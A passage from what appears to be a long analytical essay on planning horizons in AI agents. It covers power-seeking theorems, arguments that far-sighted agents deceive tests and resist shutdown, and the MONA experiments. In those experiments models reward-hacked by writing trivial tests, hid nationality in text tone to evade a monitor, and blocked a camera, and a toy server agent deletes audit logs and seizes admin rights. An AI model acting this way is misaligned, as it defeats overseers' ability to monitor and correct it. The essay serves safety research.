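where $I$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. The model does best on average by stating its true chance of success. The keyword reward is easier to game, because a model could predict only things that are almost sure to happen.

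Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model with two billion parameters. On questions that required looking up information, it averaged 50.6%, compared with 48.7% for the best rival method and 46.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gain was very small on competition mathematics, where the figures were 29.5%, 28.6% and 28.0%.

The evidence for the gap is mixed. Teaching the forecast format lowered the average on lookup questions from 38.2% to 37.4% without the middle phase, but raised it from 39.9% to 41.8% with that phase. After ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the format helped slightly even without the middle phase: the average was 47.0% with the format and 46.1% without it. Larger models, which start with more knowledge of consequences, may need the middle phase less.

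Both methods reward success at the task. Neither test gave an agent much chance to harm anyone outside the task, so we don't know whether these agents would predict an audit.

### Sutton, LeCun and the AI companies

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* supports the engineered loop as long as the world model is learned, although people often cite it against building anything elaborate into an AI system. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly programmed human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He names two of these methods, search and learning, and this loop uses both. His argument does count against writing rules about auditors by hand.

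His best evidence is the history of chess and Go, where huge searches and self-play beat programs built on expert knowledge. But winning a game is an easy goal to state. More computation helps a search raise whatever score its designers chose, even one that leaves out the logs, and gives it more chances to exploit errors in its world model. A few hand-written facts about who uses a server may be worth having, even if hand-written knowledge eventually holds back a chess program.

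Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, favours explicit planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent with a learned world model that predicts abstract features of a situation rather than every detail. The agent searches for actions with a low predicted cost. LeCun's strongest safety argument is that designers can add limits to the cost, which the agent must then take into account in every plan, including plans for tasks it never trained on.

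Such a limit works only if the world model predicts what the limit refers to, and a planner can still get around it by exploiting the model's errors. LeCun's proposal also includes a fast policy that learns to imitate the planner's results, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the results of its search, so it doesn't rely on explicit search alone.

The leading AI companies have mostly relied on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1. It had trouble scaling the search because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and because it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished reasoning reliably.

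The best argument for learned foresight is its breadth. The same training works on any task whose result a computer can check, without anyone having to build a simulator, and the model can decide when to consider alternatives. The studies of Leela and Sokoban also showed that networks can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Language models given an exact simulator, however, often ignored or misused it.

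The weakness of learned foresight is its training signal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) observes that a single pass or fail at the end of a task becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If a 200-step run fails, the result doesn't show which step was at fault. Researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps, but then someone has to decide what counts as progress. An audit done after scoring has stopped can't affect training.

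Reasoning learned in one area also may not transfer to another. Yu and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1's simulations at 0.93 in Sokoban but only 0.36 in a household environment. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### The approaches side by side

In this table, "E" marks a cell that rests mainly on experiments and "A" one that rests mainly on argument.

| | Explicit simulation before acting | Learned policy without written simulation | Policy trained to simulate in words |
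|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | Strong if the rules still hold (E) | Mostly legal chess moves, weaker strategy (E) | Success 3 to 18 points lower on Dyna-Mind's unfamiliar tasks (E) |
| Cost per decision | High, such as 400 simulations per chess move (E) | Low, sometimes one pass through the network (E) | About twice the text of the untrained model in Dyna-Mind (E) |
| Inspectability | People can read the rollouts if the model's output is readable (A) | Needs probes and interventions, which have worked in small settings (E) | Easy to read, but may not show what caused the action (E) |
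| Coverage of side effects | Whatever the model contains and the score counts (A) | Whatever training penalised (A) | Whatever training runs showed and rewards counted (A) |
| Typical failure | Chooses a plan that the model overrates (E) | Acts badly in a strange situation without warning (E) | Writes a plausible forecast with little predictive value (E) |

The experimental results come from different tasks and models, so they are not a direct comparison of the three approaches. The chess results come closest, since the same network can play with and without search.

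The row on side effects matters most for the server and is supported only by argument. With explicit simulation, a designer who learns about the auditor can add an auditor to the world model, and the next search will include it. With a learned policy, the designer has to create new training cases, retrain the agent and check that it generalises. But a policy built on a language model may already have learned to keep records from its training text, even if no designer thought of an auditor.

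## Whether a longer horizon makes an agent safer

Adding an auditor to the server agent's world model helps only if the agent also looks more than 200 steps ahead and gives weight to what it finds. The simplest argument for foresight is that Dennett's R1, the hurried people in Merton's essay and an agent that deletes logs to free disk space all do harm because they don't look ahead or give no weight to what they would see.

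But an agent that looks further ahead can also profit from slower plans. Suppose the server agent earns 1 point per step for keeping the disk clear. It could instead spend ten steps acquiring administrator rights, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 1.5 points per step indefinitely, because the other teams could no longer stop it from removing their files. Acquiring the rights is worthwhile if

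$$1.5\,\gamma^{10} > 1$$

which is true for any discount factor above about 0.96. The table puts this next to the earlier choice about the logs.

| Discount factor | Acquires the rights | Deletes the logs if an audit has a 10% chance | Deletes the logs if an audit is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.98 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.99 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.999 | yes | no | no |

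With these invented numbers, no discount factor makes the agent both leave its permissions alone and keep the logs. Without discounting, acquiring the rights produces a net gain after 30 steps, while the audit comes at step 200. An agent that discounts little enough for the audit to affect its choices will therefore also gain from acquiring the rights. Designers could subtract points for acquiring rights, but only if they thought of it in advance.

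### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Administrator rights would help with many goals besides clearing a disk. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power for this reason, whatever their goals. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun have replied that the worry comes from imagining AI systems as people.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They define the power an agent has in situation $s$ as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

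$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some range of possible goals, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$ if $R$ were its goal. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If every situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its situation has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other situation has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

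A small example shows how the horizon comes in. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which puts it in one final situation forever. It can also stay on, pass through one intermediate situation, and then settle in any of $k$ others. With random rewards as before, staying on is the better choice with probability

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next situation, so the probability is 1/2, meaning no tendency either way. With three final situations to choose from, the probability rises to 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and to about 0.75 at γ = 0.99. With 99 final situations and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.985.

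The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't assume that rewards are random. If a reward function makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping that outcome's reward with another's makes staying on best. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour staying on as favour being off, and usually more do. The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Some other results hold for every discount factor, but they require symmetries that are hard to find in real environments.

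For the same reason, a farsighted agent has an incentive both to avoid causing damage, such as breaking a vase, and to resist being switched off. Researchers who designed penalties for side effects found this too.

The theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally, that the environment has a finite number of situations, and that the agent can see all of it. Real agents rarely meet any of these conditions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the first by extending the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers, which need not be optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards other outcomes.

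A harder objection is that the theorems count the reward functions that favor seeking power, but don't give the probability that an agent will have one of them. Designers don't pick goals at random and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, usually try to specify good ones. Seeking power isn't always optimal either. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. The theorems also don't show that an agent that seeks power will take it from people.

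Turner later raised the more basic objection that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all. Many training methods use reward only to strengthen the behaviour that came before it, which could produce a collection of habits with no plan to maximise anything. This objection is weaker for agents with engineered foresight, because their search procedure explicitly looks for the actions with the highest score. The theorems are good evidence about which way a long horizon pushes such an agent, but they give little idea of how likely a particular agent is to seek power.

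### The argument for not building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, apply this kind of reasoning to policy in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They also think that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that plans far ahead and recognises a test does best by behaving well until the test is over. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a real chance to do damage.

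If nobody can test such agents safely, developers can't rely on the usual approach of building a system, testing it and then deciding whether to release it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

The argument about testing seems strong for an agent that plans far ahead and has a goal that conflicts with what people want. Deciding which agents a ban should cover is harder. METR's time horizons wouldn't identify agents that plan far ahead, because an agent can complete a long task while looking only a few steps ahead. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how long a sequence of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe this length more easily than planning, but the rule would also restrict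 harmless agents that work for a long time.

A ban would also forbid the farsighted server agent that keeps the logs. Some researchers have instead looked for ways to shorten an agent's horizon while keeping some of the benefits of foresight.

### An agent that plans only N steps ahead

The simplest such design, described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), is an agent that can act forever but is made to plan as though the world will end after $N$ steps. It builds this imaginary world from what it has learned about the real one and replans after every action, as in model predictive control, each time with the end $N$ steps away.

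An agent with $N$ = 20 would never acquire the administrator rights, because they bring a net gain only after more than 30 steps. Holtman's first reason for the design is that people find it easier to oversee an agent that doesn't build up capabilities for later use. The second is that mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. The third is that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

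The second reason works in both directions. Even if the reward function correctly counts the loss from the audit, that loss also has no effect on an agent that stops planning 180 steps too early. The agent can still do harm within its 20 steps, and how much that limit restricts it depends on what counts as a step. If one step can start a program that runs for a year, an agent that plans a single step ahead can affect the whole year.

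### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to replace the lost foresight with an overseer's. Their training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step reward hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. For example, the server agent might switch off the record of deletions and later delete files it should have kept.

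Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the points that the second one earns, so the agent learns to do both. MONA trains the agent to choose each action only for

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Switching off the record earns nothing immediately, and it earns approval only if the overseer thinks it's a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognise it as the start of a hack. It is enough that the overseer sees no reason to reward it.

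Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, for example because every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers' prompt told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

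In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality to itself through the tone of the rewritten version, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality in the original application didn't affect its decisions.

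The monitor had little to do with this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary version still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a gridworld in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to do this, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons did the task well without learning to block the camera.

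These results show that the method can work as intended, but the settings are small and the researchers designed them to produce multi-step hacks. The two language-model tasks lasted only two steps. Another experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because even ordinary training didn't lead to stable collusion.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control what happens after its current step, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. They don't rule out multi-step hacks, since the agent could take the first step of one because that step happened to look good for another reason. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

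MONA can limit an agent's performance. If the overseer's foresight were perfect, MONA would produce an optimal agent. If the overseer instead judges each action by how well an expert would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it can't learn a strong long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players until they saw how the game developed. MONA would probably have discouraged the move. Partly because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still notice and fix most reward hacking.

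The gridworld overseer had exact knowledge of the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, replaced it with a learned overseer. Using the original team's published results, Heath confirmed that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With the best learned overseer, the agent never hacked but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

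That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had barely learned to do anything. The lack of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Whether an agent stays short-sighted

Training a network myopically doesn't guarantee that it will be myopic. Sceptics ask why a system would have goals that extend beyond a training episode when training never rewards it for pursuing them. There are several possible answers, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

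The best-supported way for an agent trained on short-term rewards to start acting for later ones is a second round of selection on top of the ordinary training. Suppose a company trains 100 copies of an agent that frees server space, rewarding each copy only for the space it frees that day. Every 50 days, the company replaces the 50 worst copies with duplicates of the 50 best. Although the daily training favours agents that consider only today, the replacement favours agents whose actions today make tomorrow's work easier. In simple experiments, David Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop like this sometimes produced such non-myopic behaviour. They also found some non-myopic behaviour in a basic learning agent without an outer loop. Engineers apply a weaker version of the same selection when they keep the training settings that give the best long-run results.

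A language model might also pick up long-term aims by imitating people who have them. Or training might favour the goal "keep the disk clear" over "keep the disk clear until midnight" because the first is simpler. The most worrying possibility is that an agent with a hidden goal comes to care about what happens after training. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change its goal. Good behaviour earns more reward, so training could strengthen the long-term concern that produced it. This argument is coherent, but training might just as easily correct the goal.

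In MONA, an overseer rewards actions for their predicted usefulness in the future. An agent could learn to earn that approval by making its own long-range forecasts and choosing whatever leads to the future the overseer hopes for. It would then be planning far ahead within a single step. This may be harmless as long as the agent is only trying to predict the overseer's approval, but it becomes dangerous if the agent starts to pursue the distant outcome itself, even by methods the overseer would disapprove of.

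Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to "want" things are nearly the same property. He uses "want" only to describe the behaviour of a system that keeps steering towards some result whatever gets in its way. Long projects in the real world run into unexpected obstacles, so a system that can finish them must be good at returning to its target. Such a system would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. He adds that the target needn't be the one its designers trained it to pursue.

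Soares's argument still applies to agents that finish long tasks with short predictions, because it is about persistence, and an agent that keeps fixing whatever fails is persistent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies more convincingly that people can use short-horizon systems to pursue long-term goals. A company could run a ten-year project by asking an AI system every morning for the best next step. The company would keep pursuing its goal, but the persistence would come from the people, who could change the goal or stop. This seems right as long as the people actually make the decisions. If they approve every suggestion without reading it, and the system reads its own notes from the day before, the people and the system together start to look like the agent that Soares describes. Developers also have a commercial reason to move towards this arrangement, since checking each step is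 slow.

### Predicting far while optimising near

Predicting distant outcomes is separate from optimising for them. The problem with the server agent was that a single discount factor set both how much the audit mattered and how much the agent gained from administrator rights. With MONA, the agent's own discount factor is effectively 0, while the overseer can give the audit full weight.

Suppose the chance of an audit is 10%. The overseer subtracts the expected loss of 10 points from the value of deleting the logs, which leaves deletion worth 0 and compression worth 8, so the agent compresses them. The agent also has no reason to acquire administrator rights, because the first of the ten steps earns 0 points, ordinary work earns 1, and later gains don't count. No discount factor in the earlier table led the agent to make both choices.

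The overseer now has to think of the auditor, estimate the chance of an audit correctly and give the loss enough weight. If it doesn't think of the auditor, deletion is worth 10 again. Deleting the logs is also a single step, so the ban on multi-step planning doesn't prevent it, and the overseer's forecast is the only protection.

An obvious way to help the overseer is to give it simulations, but this can bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval, from the safest to the least safe:

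1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer did the rest of the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast for the overseer.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, and the result determines the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator.
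6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They used the second kind in their main experiments. They also tried something close to the fourth in the loan task. A frozen copy of a model made the decision, and its score became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because this led the frozen model to make decisions that scored better. A prediction market could cause the same failure if its traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score.

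The more accurately an overseer's tools predict the final score, the more an agent can gain by arranging things to suit those tools. One possible compromise is to use simulations only to lower approval, never to raise it. The agent would then gain nothing from a future that the simulator rated highly, though it could still learn to prefer actions whose harm the simulator misses. Another is to use the simulator only after training, in a guard that checks the agent's actions, which at least avoids training the agent to exploit it. Forecasters without goals of their own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, would suit either role, but someone would still have to ask them about the auditor.

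Some harms remain even with a careful overseer. Small actions that each deserve approval can add up to damage, as when an agent deletes one unimportant file at every step until nobody can reconstruct last year's events. An agent may also flatter the overseer within a single answer, and MONA does not discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but they expect this to severely restrict agents much more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.
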